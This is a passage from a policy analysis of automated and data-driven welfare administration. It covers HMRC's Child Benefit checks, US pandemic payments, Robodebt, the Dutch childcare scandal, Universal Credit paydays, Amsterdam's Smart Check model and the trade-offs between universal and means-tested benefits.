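The missing check explains only part of the increase. If HMRC had cleared the 5,327 families first, it would still have suspended almost as many eligible families as ineligible ones. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible claims to its later decision to let people confirm by telephone, without sending documents, that they lived in Britain. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of proof. Some families cleared in the rollout may have been ineligible, and some refused in the pilot may only have failed to send the right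 documents.

### A change that nobody reviewed

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. The Home Office matched two sets of records, and HMRC staff then suspended the payments and judged the evidence. No AI system acted on its own, but having a person handle every case did little to protect eligible families because the process required staff to suspend payments before asking questions.

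At a workshop in May 2025, staff agreed to drop the employment check and lengthen the letter. No single senior official was responsible for the programme, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the changes or asked HMRC's customer service specialists about the letter. A cross-government board that reviews data sharing was considering the programme at the time and gave its final approval in July without hearing about the changes. It therefore relied on results from a process HMRC had already decided to alter. HMRC saw the changes as internal matters outside the board's remit, but the board says it would expect to hear about major ones.

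HMRC was slow to notice the problem. It opened only about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. In mid-October, as calls from claimants increased, it realised that something was wrong, but it still opened nearly 10,000 more in the two weeks from 13 October. Families had a month to reply to the letter, so some of their difficulties came to light well after the suspension. HMRC saw no rise in complaints about Child Benefit as a whole, which is unsurprising because the enquiries affected only about 0.3% of families.

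Slow work limited the damage. When HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, another 14,666 matches had passed the initial checks, but nobody had yet acted on them. An automated system following the same process could have suspended payments in all of those cases on the day the matches arrived.

### The repair and the 2026 restart

HMRC taught its temporary staff a simplified version of the employment check, and by mid-November had used it to restore and backdate 5,327 payments. The staff could evidently have done some version of the check from the start. HMRC also set up a dedicated call team, apologised, gave people four more weeks to send evidence and offered compensation for financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200.

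Between August and February it handled more than 22,500 calls, nearly one for every enquiry. By the end of December it had completed 93% of the enquiries into families it found eligible, leaving about 1,000 of these families waiting into the new year. It could not tell the auditors the average time families had gone without their money.

HMRC still expects the first rollout to save £60 million, compared with the £128 million it initially assumed for the year. It could have kept nearly all of that £60 million and still given eligible families another month to reply before it suspended any payments. At 2026-27 rates, Child Benefit for two children is about £195 a month, so paying that amount to all 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the savings.

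HMRC adopted this approach when it restarted the programme in March 2026. Families now have at least a month to respond before HMRC suspends payments, and those who miss the deadline have another month before it makes a final decision. HMRC again starts with the employment check. The initial form has 15 questions, and families no longer need letters from schools or doctors. The travel data include ferries and trains. HMRC also excludes several groups before contacting anyone, such as people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland and parents whose child was born after the absence.

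The restart was also much slower. HMRC opened 50 enquiries a week at first, while a separate team checked how staff handled every case, and moved to 100 a week in the second half of April. At that rate, the 14,666 matches left over from 2025 would take nearly three years, so HMRC plans to speed up as it becomes more confident in the process. The National Audit Office wants HMRC to keep using data in new ways, but to control the risks better.

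### Pandemic payments in the United States

Child Benefit shows what can go wrong when an agency checks people already on its register. American payments during the COVID-19 pandemic show how hard it is to reach people who are not on any register without also paying thieves.

In 2020 and 2021 Congress approved three rounds of cheques, the first worth up to $1,200 per adult. The cheques were nearly universal, as most citizens with incomes below $75,000, or $150,000 for a married couple, could get the full amount. Congress also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance for self-employed people and others outside ordinary unemployment insurance. People had to apply for this aid, but until December 2020 they could simply declare their work history and eligibility.

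The cheques reached around 165 million Americans, according to *Stimulus Checks*, a summary by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. About 2% were improper payments, meaning they were for the wrong amount or went to the wrong person. The GAO reported that rate in September 2020, so the figure does not cover the later rounds.

GAO's *Millions of People May Still Be Eligible For COVID-19 Stimulus Payments* (2022) reports that possibly 9 to 10 million people, or about 5% of those eligible, got nothing. The tax agency had records only of people who had filed tax returns, and people with little or no income don't have to file. Those who had trouble getting paid included homeless people, people without bank accounts or internet access, and families with mixed immigration status.

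A second register helped fill some of the gaps. Researchers cited in the Star-Telegram estimated that 94% of eligible people over 60 received a cheque, and credited the government's efforts to reach people already drawing Social Security. The figure for eligible Hispanic people was 87%.

Pandemic Unemployment Assistance had far more improper payments. The Department of Labor put the rate at 35.9%, according to AEI, an American think tank. Known overpayments made up 17.0% of the programme's payments, and the department could not establish whether another 17.4% were valid. Many of these unverified payments may have gone to people who had lost their work but could not document it.

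Identity theft seems to have been the most common kind of fraud, according to The Washington Times (2022). The GAO's *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance* describes one email address in a sample of unemployment payments that was linked to more than 2,000 others. In April 2020 only 35% of the states that answered the GAO's survey were checking government-issued identity documents, rising to 58% by June and eventually to 85%. The GAO also warns that a state that applies a new check only to new claims remains exposed, because it keeps paying fraudulent claims it has already approved.

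GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud across all unemployment programmes during the pandemic totalled $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of benefits paid. The GAO found higher rates in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance than in the other programmes. The Department of Labor replied that the estimate was probably too high, but did not dispute that fraud had been rampant early in the pandemic (Government Executive, *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says*, 2023). States told the GAO they had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of the estimated total.

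Factors other than universality contribute to the gap between 2% and 35.9%. The unemployment figure includes payments that nobody could confirm as correct or incorrect. A false unemployment claim was also more lucrative, because at the average of $232 a week it would exceed a $1,200 cheque in six weeks. And states could not confirm self-employed people's work history with an employer, as they normally would.

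The cheques also had an advantage that had little to do with being universal. The tax agency mostly paid people it already had records of, often into bank accounts on file, so a thief could not simply invent a claimant. But for the same reason, it missed people it had no record of. States could accept applications for unemployment aid from people who were on no existing list, but this also let in applicants using stolen names.

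Programme A would need both methods. The agency could pay families on its register automatically and let the rest apply, as Denmark did with its payment in 2020. It could then focus its identity checks on those who applied. If one family in 20 had to apply, an agency paying 6.9 million families would have about 345,000 identities to check. Many applicants would be recent migrants, homeless families and others who find it hardest to prove who they are.

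## Correcting a rule that gives the wrong result

An agency can identify everyone, hold the right facts about them and calculate every payment as the rule requires, and still leave a family without money it should get. Suppose Programme A pays whichever parent a child is staying with on the first night of the month. If the computer sends a mother of two £180 instead of £200, it has misapplied the rule, and recalculating the payment will catch the mistake. But suppose her children spend the first night of every month with their father and all the other nights with her. He gets £200 and she gets nothing. The computer has followed the rule, so a second program will produce the same result and an auditor will record no error.

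Tests cannot show that a rule gives the wrong result, because testers use the rule to decide what the right result is. Someone has to compare the result with something outside the rule, such as the purpose of the programme or a higher law. In Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, that took years, and by then each country's rule had affected tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

### Robodebt

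The Australian scheme known as Robodebt began in 2015 and looked for overpaid benefits going back to the 2010-11 financial year. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only their earnings over a much longer period. The scheme spread annual earnings evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the average with the amounts people had reported while claiming. If the average was higher, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt, unless the person could prove otherwise.

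Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (The real formula had more steps.) A casual worker and an office worker each claim for half the year and report no earnings while claiming. Only the casual worker is telling the truth.

| | Casual worker | Office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of 13 fortnights off benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
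| Earnings in each of 13 fortnights on benefit | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Annual earnings on the tax record | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit actually due per fortnight | A$500 | A$75 |
| Real overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Debt according to averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |

The two tax records are identical, so averaging gives the same result for both people. That result could justify an official asking for payslips, but it could not prove a debt. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed the scheme for the official inquiry, notes in Austaxpolicy that averaging assumes steady earnings all year. That is especially unlikely for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He warned about the method in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*.

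The computer followed the agency's instruction to divide annual earnings by 26, but that instruction did not match the law. A test against the instruction would have found nothing wrong. A second team writing its own program from the statute would have asked for fortnightly earnings and discovered that the agency often did not have them. The harm came from simplification, because the agency used one annual figure instead of the 26 fortnightly figures the law required.

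The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government did not stop raising debts solely on averages until November 2019. In the meantime, the tribunal that heard benefit appeals rejected averaging in many decisions, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Each decision could help the person who had appealed, but the computer kept sending the same kind of debt to everyone else.

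The Federal Court ruled against the robodebt scheme in 2019, and the government reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020, The New Daily (2023) reports. The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the total it tried to recover at A$1.73 billion, in unlawful debts raised against more than 400,000 people.

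### The Dutch childcare benefit scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of parents' childcare costs, and a larger part for parents with low incomes. Parents must pay the rest themselves and be able to prove they did. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance, based on estimates, and settles the final amount after the year ends. For years it treated the requirement to pay and prove the rest as all or nothing, so a parent who could not account for a small part of the cost could lose the whole year's benefit.

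Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year and the benefit covers 90% of it. A mother receives €9,000 and must pay the other €1,000 herself, but she can prove she paid only €500 of it. Under a proportional rule, she would be entitled to 90% of the €9,500 she can document, or €8,550, and would repay €450. Under the strict rule, she owed the full €9,000, which is 20 times as much.

From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and staff checked those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and gave staff no explanation for a high score. The model influenced which families were checked, and the repayment rule determined how much they lost if their records had a gap. With a proportional rule, the biased selection would still have been wrong, but the mother in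 the example would have lost €450. If staff had chosen applications at random, the strict rule would still have ruined families, though a different mix of them.

The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the same legislation allowed proportionate decisions. Until then, a lawyer who checked a €9,000 debt against the court's rulings could have found it correct. The National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of some 230 families in 2017, and journalists, lawyers and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the matter. In December 2020 the report of a parliamentary inquiry, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), blamed legislators and judges as well as officials. The government resigned the following month. It promised affected parents at least €30,000 each and has since recognised more than 40,000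 victims.

Complexity and a lack of discretion both did harm in this case. The benefit required so many facts about hours, costs, income and providers that honest parents easily made mistakes, and officials believed they had no power to treat small mistakes more leniently. The repayment rule itself was so simple that an overseer could have checked it in seconds.

### Two paydays in one month

Universal Credit assesses people over monthly periods, starting from the date of their claim, and counts the pay they receive in each period. Danielle Johnson, who served school dinners, earned £472 a month and received it on the last working day. She had claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her assessment periods started on the last day of a month. When that day was on a weekend or a bank holiday, her employer paid her early, so two months' wages could fall into one period and none into the next.

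At the time, someone in her position could earn £192 a month before each further pound reduced her Universal Credit by 63p (now 55p). Her maximum award was about £950.

| How two months' wages arrive | Award for first period | Award for second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| £472 in each period | £773.60 | £773.60 | £1,547.20 |
| £944 in the first, nothing in the second | £476.24 | £950.00 | £1,426.24 |

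The second pattern costs her £120.96, which is 63% of the £192 allowance she could not use in the period without wages. In 2018 a claimant with her dates would have lost the allowance four times, or about £484. Johnson's own estimate was £500 a year. A neighbour with the same job and pay who had claimed mid-month would have lost nothing.

The swings also harmed claimants. Erin Barrett, a hospital healthcare assistant, received more than £900 for some months and as little as £55 for others. She fell about £1,800 behind with her rent and had to use a food bank. Universal Credit was supposed to encourage people to work, but Claire Woods gave up a planned route into a National Health Service career because the service pays on the last working day of the month. She took jobs as a secretary and a waitress instead.

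Johnson, Barrett, Woods and a fourth mother, Katie Stewart, took the government to court. In 2019 the High Court held that officials had misread the regulations and could adjust for early pay. The Court of Appeal disagreed. In *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (Rose, 2020), it accepted that the regulations counted pay when it arrived, partly so that a computer could calculate awards without an officer having to judge what each payment was for. The system had therefore applied the rule correctly, but the court held that the government had acted irrationally, and so unlawfully, by making no exception for these claimants.

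DWP had argued that a system for millions of people needs clear lines, and that any clear line produces hard cases. Rose agreed in general but distinguished this problem from ordinary bad luck. It was common, perhaps affecting 85,000 claimants, and predictable from the calendar. It served no purpose of the scheme, and claimants could do nothing to avoid it. Rose also pointed out that the regulations already departed from actual receipts when this suited the government, for example by assuming that savings above a certain level produce an income.

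The department also objected to the cost. One of its witnesses said a rebuilt calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, before counting any delay to Universal Credit, and another spoke of many hundreds of millions. The lower figure comes to about £86 for each of 85,000 people, less than Johnson lost each time the rule gave the wrong result. Rose did not believe programmers would have to start again, since ministers had amended the regulations many times "without fatally upsetting the computer". In 2012 officials had told a minister that safeguards could flag unusual changes in earnings.

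In November 2020 the government added a rule that officials "may", but need not, move one of two monthly wages into a different assessment period. Osborne reports in *UC and 'double payment' of wages* that the department planned to do this by hand and to rely considerably on claimants to spot the problem. The original rule had failed because it had no exception, and the correction depended on officials using their discretion and claimants noticing the error. People still had to appeal individually over some months before the change. In *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, an Upper Tribunal judge set aside four decisions from 2020 as unlawful and sent them back to the department.

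The rule harmed Johnson mainly because it was simple and counted all pay by the date it arrived. But even here, better data might have been enough to prevent the harm without changing the rule. The tax authority's guidance asked employers to report the contractual payday when they paid early. If employers had followed it, people with a fixed payday at the end of the month would not have had the problem, although those whose contracts specified the last working day might still have had it.

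All three programmes were means-tested. Programme A doesn't average earnings or count paydays, so it would have avoided both wage problems, but it could still have a harsh repayment rule. If a parent reported a child's move abroad a month late, a government could reclaim that month's £100 or, following the Dutch approach, the whole year's £1,200.

### Five ways to put things right

The mother whose children spend the first night of the month with their father could get her money in several ways. Parliament could list her situation as an exception, or let officials depart from the rule whenever it causes serious hardship. The computer could pass her claim to a person. She could appeal, or parliament could change the rule for all separated parents.

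| Correction | Work for the overseer | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Listed exception | Test how it combines with the others, and check the facts it needs | People arrange or misreport facts to fit it |
| General hardship clause | Compare similar cases without a right answer to check against | Officials favour persuasive claimants, or never use the clause |
| Referral to a person | Check who gets referred and whether staff really decide | Managers use staff to approve what the computer has decided |
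| Appeal | Run an independent tribunal and pass on what it learns | The agency settles with those who appeal and keeps the rule |
| Change for everyone | Test the new rule and recalculate past payments | A government makes its own mistake lawful |

A listed exception is easiest to check when it uses a fact the agency already has. The double payday is a good candidate, because the dates of weekends and bank holidays are public and employers already report wages. DWP worried that claimants would report a double payment only when it was to their advantage. That objection is fair if the system relies on self-reporting, but weaker if a computer makes the adjustment whenever two similar monthly wages arrive in one period. The exception for separated parents is harder to check, because somebody has to count the nights the children spend with each parent.

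A hardship clause needs only one sentence of law and can cover situations that nobody foresaw. But officials then have to decide what hardship means, and auditors have no right answer to check their decisions against. Officials may also forget the clause or be afraid to use it. Publishing how often each office grants hardship payments, along with a random sample of refusals, would help with both problems.

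Sheehy and Ng's *The Challenges of AI Decision-Making in Government and Administrative Law* proposes a "Golden Rule" under which the computer could approve claims on its own, but a person would have to review any proposed refusal. This protects claimants from wrongful refusals, the more harmful kind of mistake, and costs less than reviewing every claim. If an agency handled a million claims and the computer proposed refusing a fifth of them, spending half an hour on each refusal would take 100,000 hours. Fraudsters would also learn that no person checks the claims the computer approves, so the agency would need to audit a sample of them.

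The proposal would have covered Robodebt if a debt counted as a negative decision, as it surely should. It might have missed Johnson's case, because the computer approved an award for her every month, although some of the awards were too small. If every reduction counted as a refusal, officials would receive a huge number of Universal Credit awards, most of which had fallen for a good reason.

Referring a case to a person also does little good unless that person can change the result. Australia's aged care system uses an algorithm, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to classify how much home support older people need. Since November 2025 human assessors have not been able to override it, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. In June 2026 the government let staff correct the information that goes into the tool, but not the tool's conclusion, HelloCare (2026)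 reports. That would help someone whose assessor had ticked the wrong box, but not someone whose needs the algorithm weighed badly, which was the main complaint.

Changing the rule for everyone is the only listed correction that applies to people who never complained. Mistakes in making such a change can also do the most harm. A government can change a rule to protect itself, as Denmark arguably did when it postponed the expiry of debts it could not document. But when a fault is common and predictable, like Johnson's, there seems to be little reason to make thousands of people each ask for a correction.

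### How exceptions accumulate

Each exception is usually reasonable. Suppose Programme A's legislators respond to the separated mother by paying whichever parent has the child for more nights. Then a child spends three weeks in hospital, and they count those nights for the parent the child lived with before. A father complains that his former partner is ignoring a court order, so they exclude nights that breach an order. These three amendments have replaced one easily checked date with a record of nights that no register holds, and added two exceptions to it. If all three interact, a tester has eight combinations to try instead of one.

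Political pressure also favors adding exceptions and keeping them. A family that would benefit from an exception can explain its case to a newspaper or a court, while programmers, auditors and other claimants each bear only a small part of the burden. Removing an exception takes money from people who know they receive it. The legislature therefore hears good arguments for adding each exception and hardly any for repealing one.

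Universal Credit's regulations have accumulated exceptions. They disregard compensation for certain illnesses, for forced labour during the Second World War and for the 2017 Manchester bombing, all of which are easy to defend. Rose observes that many provisions have an "A" after their number because ministers inserted them later. The correction made after *Johnson* covers only people paid monthly, and other claimants brought their own challenges. In *Pantellerisco v SSWP*, a mother of three challenged how monthly assessment worked with the benefit cap, a limit on a household's total benefits. The judge had already heard the case when he learned that the Court of Appeal was considering very similar arguments in *Johnson*.

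Rose had predicted that a narrow exception would not lead to legitimate demands from people in quite different circumstances. She may have been right about the law, since the Court of Appeal rejected the benefit cap challenge in 2021. But the parties still had to argue the case, and advisers and officials now also have to know the boundary between monthly and other pay.

A general hardship clause can slow the growth in exceptions by covering rare cases without a new rule for each. It can also hide complexity if officials build up an unwritten list of situations in which they grant relief. One compromise is to let officials use the clause for rare cases, count how often they give each reason, and write a rule only for reasons that recur. Giving each listed exception an expiry date would also help, because somebody would have to argue for keeping it.

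### Getting through to a person

Rights to an interview or an appeal are useful only if people can exercise them. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) studies a lawsuit over food benefits (SNAP) in Missouri, where applicants had to complete an interview, usually by calling a congested phone line. Some called 10 or 20 times without getting through. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. In nearly half of all refusals, the state turned people down for missing a step such as the interview, not because it had found them ineligible. The judge ruled that the state had violated the applicants' right to a fair procedure.

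Daw and colleagues call this failure "emergent arbitrariness" because it came from the interaction between demand, staffing and the interview requirement, not from a line of code requiring the state to refuse these people. An auditor could confirm that every refusal followed the rule about missed interviews and still not detect the failure. The standard audit of SNAP payments would not have detected it either, because it measures only the accuracy of payments to people who were approved.

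The usual formula for staffing a call centre assumes that people who hang up are gone for good. A shopper may well go elsewhere, but someone who needs food has to call again. If 100 people need an interview, 32% of calls fail and everybody keeps trying, the centre will receive about 147 calls:

100 / (1 − 0.32) ≈ 147

If half of the calls failed, it would receive 200. Failed calls therefore lead to more calls, and an agency that ignores this will hire too few people.

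Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff, while it was struggling to keep the ones it had. Daw and colleagues built a model that includes repeat calls and fitted it to data from the court documents. In the model, the state could get the same improvement with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or had people renew their claims less often. Nobody has yet shown this in a working call centre, but field experiments support the idea that procedure matters. Daw and colleagues cite a Los Angeles trial in which letting applicants choose when to call for their interview increased approvals by 6%.

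The Missouri findings give some support to simple rules, because an agency that needs to know only whether a child lives in the country has less reason to interview anyone. But they also show that a hardship clause or a right to human review takes staff time that is easy to overlook. A government that underfunds this work can deny people's rights without refusing any requests.

Appeals have a similar limitation. Daw and colleagues draw on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who studied American disability benefits and argued that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. In the Australian aged care reviews, according to Aged Care Guide, reviewers upheld 92 assessments and changed or set aside 132, so applicants succeeded in 59% of the decided cases. A further 215 people withdrew, and 102 requests had no legal standing. The high success rate suggests a real problem,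 but people who ask for a review are a selective group, so the rate can't be applied to all assessments.

People seem to care whether they can challenge a decision made by AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) ran a survey experiment in Britain in which participants read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read about services run by people and others about services that used AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency increased trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. When the descriptions said AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or contest, both trust and perceived control fell sharply.

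The participants were reacting to descriptions that drew attention to the risks, rather than to a letter about their own rent. The experiment also measured people's feelings about control rather than their actual control, and an agency could improve those feelings by advertising a right of appeal that hardly anyone manages to use.

### What Australia and the Netherlands have changed

The Netherlands mainly changed how the state treats mistakes. In 2020 parliament amended the general law on means-tested benefits to give officials more discretion in cases of hardship and to compensate parents. The tax administration must now consider whether a recovery is proportionate, so the mother with €500 of missing receipts should no longer owe €9,000. The government also plans to replace the benefit with flat childcare funding. It did less about automated decisions. In 2022 it opened a public register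 of government algorithms, in which registration was voluntary at first, and most of the binding limits still came from EU data protection law.

In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) set out a much broader programme of 57 recommendations. It asked the government to consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain-language explanations and published algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. The commission recommended that the benefits agency take each debtor's circumstances into account and normally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. It also wanted the agency to alert senior officials to important tribunal decisions, and the tribunal's successor to publish them. These last two measures would have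 made it harder for the agency to keep using averaging after repeatedly losing on it at the tribunal.

Progress on the framework has been slow. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025), but in July 2026 it was still promising to develop the framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). That September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, with a power to override them, and a right to fast review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

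OPC's official drafting guidance, *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), now tells departments that a system needs express authority in legislation before it can make an administrative decision. This limit would force a government to ask parliament first, but it does not restrict what parliament can authorise. As introduced, the 2026 bill to reform the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, expressly allowed computers to make decisions involving discretion and evaluative judgement. UTS (2026) objected that such decisions have no single right answer and are therefore more dangerous to automate than a complicated calculation. Parliament passed the NDIS reforms in August.

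Aged care, by contrast, has moved slightly toward human oversight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation in April 2026, and senators later voted for a bill to let assessors override the algorithm. The minister, whose party had opposed the bill, then promised a form of human oversight for contested decisions (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). By September, Chaney was complaining that the government's remedy covered only "clearly incorrect" results. That test may exclude most disputes, because the classification depends on weighing someone's needs.

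Australia is also returning to automated penalties for unemployed people who don't meet their obligations. The government began suspending some of the most severe penalties more than two years ago because of errors in the IT system and failures to follow social security policy. Brookes (2026) reported in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that these penalties would resume in late October 2026, with changes to the software and better training for staff. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

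## The cost of paying everyone, and who gains or loses

Programme A avoids many of these corrections, but it gives most of its money to families who are not poor. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how well a means test identifies poor families and partly on what people consider fair.

Suppose a government has £20,000 a month for 1,000 children, 200 of them poor. A flat payment gives each child £20. A means test is meant to pay only the poor children, but 40 of them get nothing, perhaps because their parents never applied, and 80 children who are not poor get paid. The money then goes to 240 children, who get £83.33 each.

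| | Flat payment | Means test |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to each child who gets one | £20 | £83.33 |
| Poor children paid | 200 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Other children paid | 800 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Average for all 200 poor children | £20 | £66.67 |
| Share of the money going to poor children | 20% | 67% |
| Least that any poor child gets | £20 | £0 |

People who want to help poor children as a group as much as possible will prefer the means test, which gives them over three times as much on average. The means test also does better if small payments achieve little. If decent meals cost £50 a month, for example, it covers them for 160 poor children and the flat payment covers them for none. But people who care most about the worst-off will prefer the flat payment, because the means test gives nothing to 40 poor children, whose parents may be struggling with much more than forms. So will people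 who think that children in the same position should get the same amount.

Before administrative costs, a means test need only be more likely to pay a poor child than a better-off one to give poor children more on average than a flat payment would. Here the chances are 80% and 10%. Savings on administration are unlikely to reverse the result. The agency could spend £14,000 of the £20,000 on running the means test, and poor children would still get £4,000 between them, as much as from a flat payment that cost nothing to run. With a fixed budget, the 40 poor children the means test misses are a much stronger argument for paying everyone than the savings on administration.

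The economists Rema Hanna and Benjamin Olken made this comparison with survey data from Indonesia and Peru in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers* (2018). Many people in such countries work informally and pay no income tax, so officials cannot look up their incomes and instead estimate a household's living standard from what they can observe, such as its housing and possessions. Hanna and Olken used this method to predict each household's consumption, then drew the eligibility line at different points, each time sharing the same budget among the households below it. They counted an extra dollar as worth more to a poorer household. Despite its errors, targeting did considerably better than paying everyone, because the poor households it reached got much larger payments.

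Whether the means test or the flat payment does better depends on how much worse it is to miss someone who has very little. One way to weight this is to count the hardship of living on £x a month as 1/x², so halving someone's money quadruples their hardship. If each poor child in the example has £100 a month from other sources, the means test still leaves less total hardship among poor children. The flat payment does better only if that other income is below about £18 a month. So a country with no other safety net has a stronger reason to pay everyone than one where a missed family has other support.

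The budget may not be fixed, though. In *The Paradox of Redistribution* (1998), Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme argued that rich countries with broad programmes had reduced poverty and inequality more than those that aimed benefits at the poor, partly because middle-class voters will pay for a system they use. Later studies have found a weaker relationship. In the example, voters would have to agree to more than triple the budget, to about £66,700, before a flat payment gave poor children as much on average as the means test.

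### Why people who qualify do not apply

The assumption that 40 children are missed is plausible. For means-tested benefits, "incomplete take-up is the rule rather than the exception", according to the OECD working paper *Using AI to manage minimum income benefits and unemployment assistance*. DWP estimated that about 65% of the pensioner families entitled to Pension Credit received it in 2022-23. USDA estimated that about 88% of eligible people participated in SNAP in fiscal year 2022.

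Take-up can be high when a large bill gives people a reason to apply. *Voorstel voor een Wet financiering kinderopvang* (Internetconsultatie.nl, 2025), the Dutch government's draft explanatory memorandum on childcare funding, cites an estimate that about 3% of working parents with children in childcare did not use the childcare benefit they were entitled to in 2021. The share was slightly higher among low-income households. The estimate excludes parents who avoided childcare altogether because they were worried about having to repay the benefit, and nobody knows how many there are.

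Complicated forms put off some people who qualify, but can also put off people who don't. Henrik Kleven and Wojciech Kopczuk modelled this trade-off in *Transfer Program Complexity and the Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2011). In their model, asking for more evidence helps an agency distinguish deserving applicants from others, but makes applying harder for everybody. People apply only if the expected award is worth more to them than the effort.

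Suppose an agency offers £1,000 a year and requires applicants to fill in a long form. The two poor families below have the same income, but one is in crisis. It has no printer and has lost half its documents.

| Family | Cost of applying | Chance of an award | Expected value of £1,000 award | Expected value of £1,200 award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, well organised | £200 | 90% | £900, applies | £1,080, applies |
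| Poor, in crisis | £1,000 | 90% | £900, does not apply | £1,080, applies |
| Better off | £200 | 10% | £100, does not apply | £120, does not apply |

If a short form took a quarter of the effort but gave the better-off family a 30% chance of an award, all three families would apply. The long form keeps out the better-off family, but also the family in crisis, one of the two the programme exists for. Raising the award brings that family back without attracting the better-off one. Kleven and Kopczuk similarly find that a government may do best to pay more than the minimum it wants people to have, because generosity can screen applicants better than complexity does. In their model, the best programmes are either universal or quite complex.

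Field evidence suggests that different obstacles screen out different people. *Self-Targeting* (2016), by Vivi Alatas and colleagues, describes an experiment in Indonesia in which some villages asked households to apply in person, while others screened them automatically. Applying in person produced a poorer group of recipients, because richer households mostly stayed away. *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), by Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, examines the closure of local Social Security offices in the United States. After the closures, the number of people receiving disability benefits in the surrounding areas fell by 16%, with the largest falls among people with moderately severe conditions and little education.

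AI could make complexity much less effective at screening out applicants. An assistant that completed the long form with almost no effort from the applicant would help the family in crisis, but it would also make a 10% chance of £1,000 worth pursuing for the better-off family. The agency would then have to rely on its own checks to reject people who previously would not have applied. This might improve take-up but also increase the overseer's work.

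### Choosing whom to investigate in Amsterdam

With a means test, officials must also decide whom to investigate. Amsterdam tried to make that decision fairly with a model called Smart Check, which selected welfare applications that seemed to need a closer look before the city paid. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun reported on the experiment in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

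With the national childcare benefit scandal in mind, the city took many of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a model whose workings people could inspect, consulted outside specialists and welfare recipients, and tested for bias. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It did not use nationality, gender or age, but in early tests it still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. The developers changed the weight of cases in the training data, which largely removed the difference in their tests.

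In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also selected more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding cases that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

One likely reason is that the model learned from past investigations, which covered only people officials had chosen to investigate, and new applicants were a different group. A bias test on old cases therefore could not guarantee fair results on new ones, and an overseer would have had to keep testing for bias as long as the model was in use.

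Even with a stable model, Amsterdam would have had to choose between kinds of fairness. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 applications in the first group and 200 in the second contain an error. A model flags 80% of the incorrect applications and 10% of the correct ones in both groups, so people who submit correct applications face the same risk in either group. Yet 53% of its flags in the first group are wrong, compared with 33% in the second. To make those shares equal, the city would have to flag correct applications at different rates in the two groups or detect errors at different rates. Selecting people at random would not make the shares equal either. Everyone would face the same risk, but on average about 90% of those selected in the first group and 80% in the second would have submitted a correct application. The city would also find fewer errors for the same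 number of investigations.

Programme A would have far less to investigate, but it would still need to select families for residence checks, and that selection could be biased too.

### Taking the payment back through tax

A government can pay everyone and still leave richer families with no more than a means test would. Suppose a means test reduces a £100 monthly payment by 10p for every pound of income above £2,000. The government could instead pay everyone £100 and charge a tax of 10p in the pound on income between £2,000 and £3,000.

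| Monthly income | Means-tested payment | Universal payment | New tax | Net gain with universal payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,500 | £100 | £100 | £0 | £100 |
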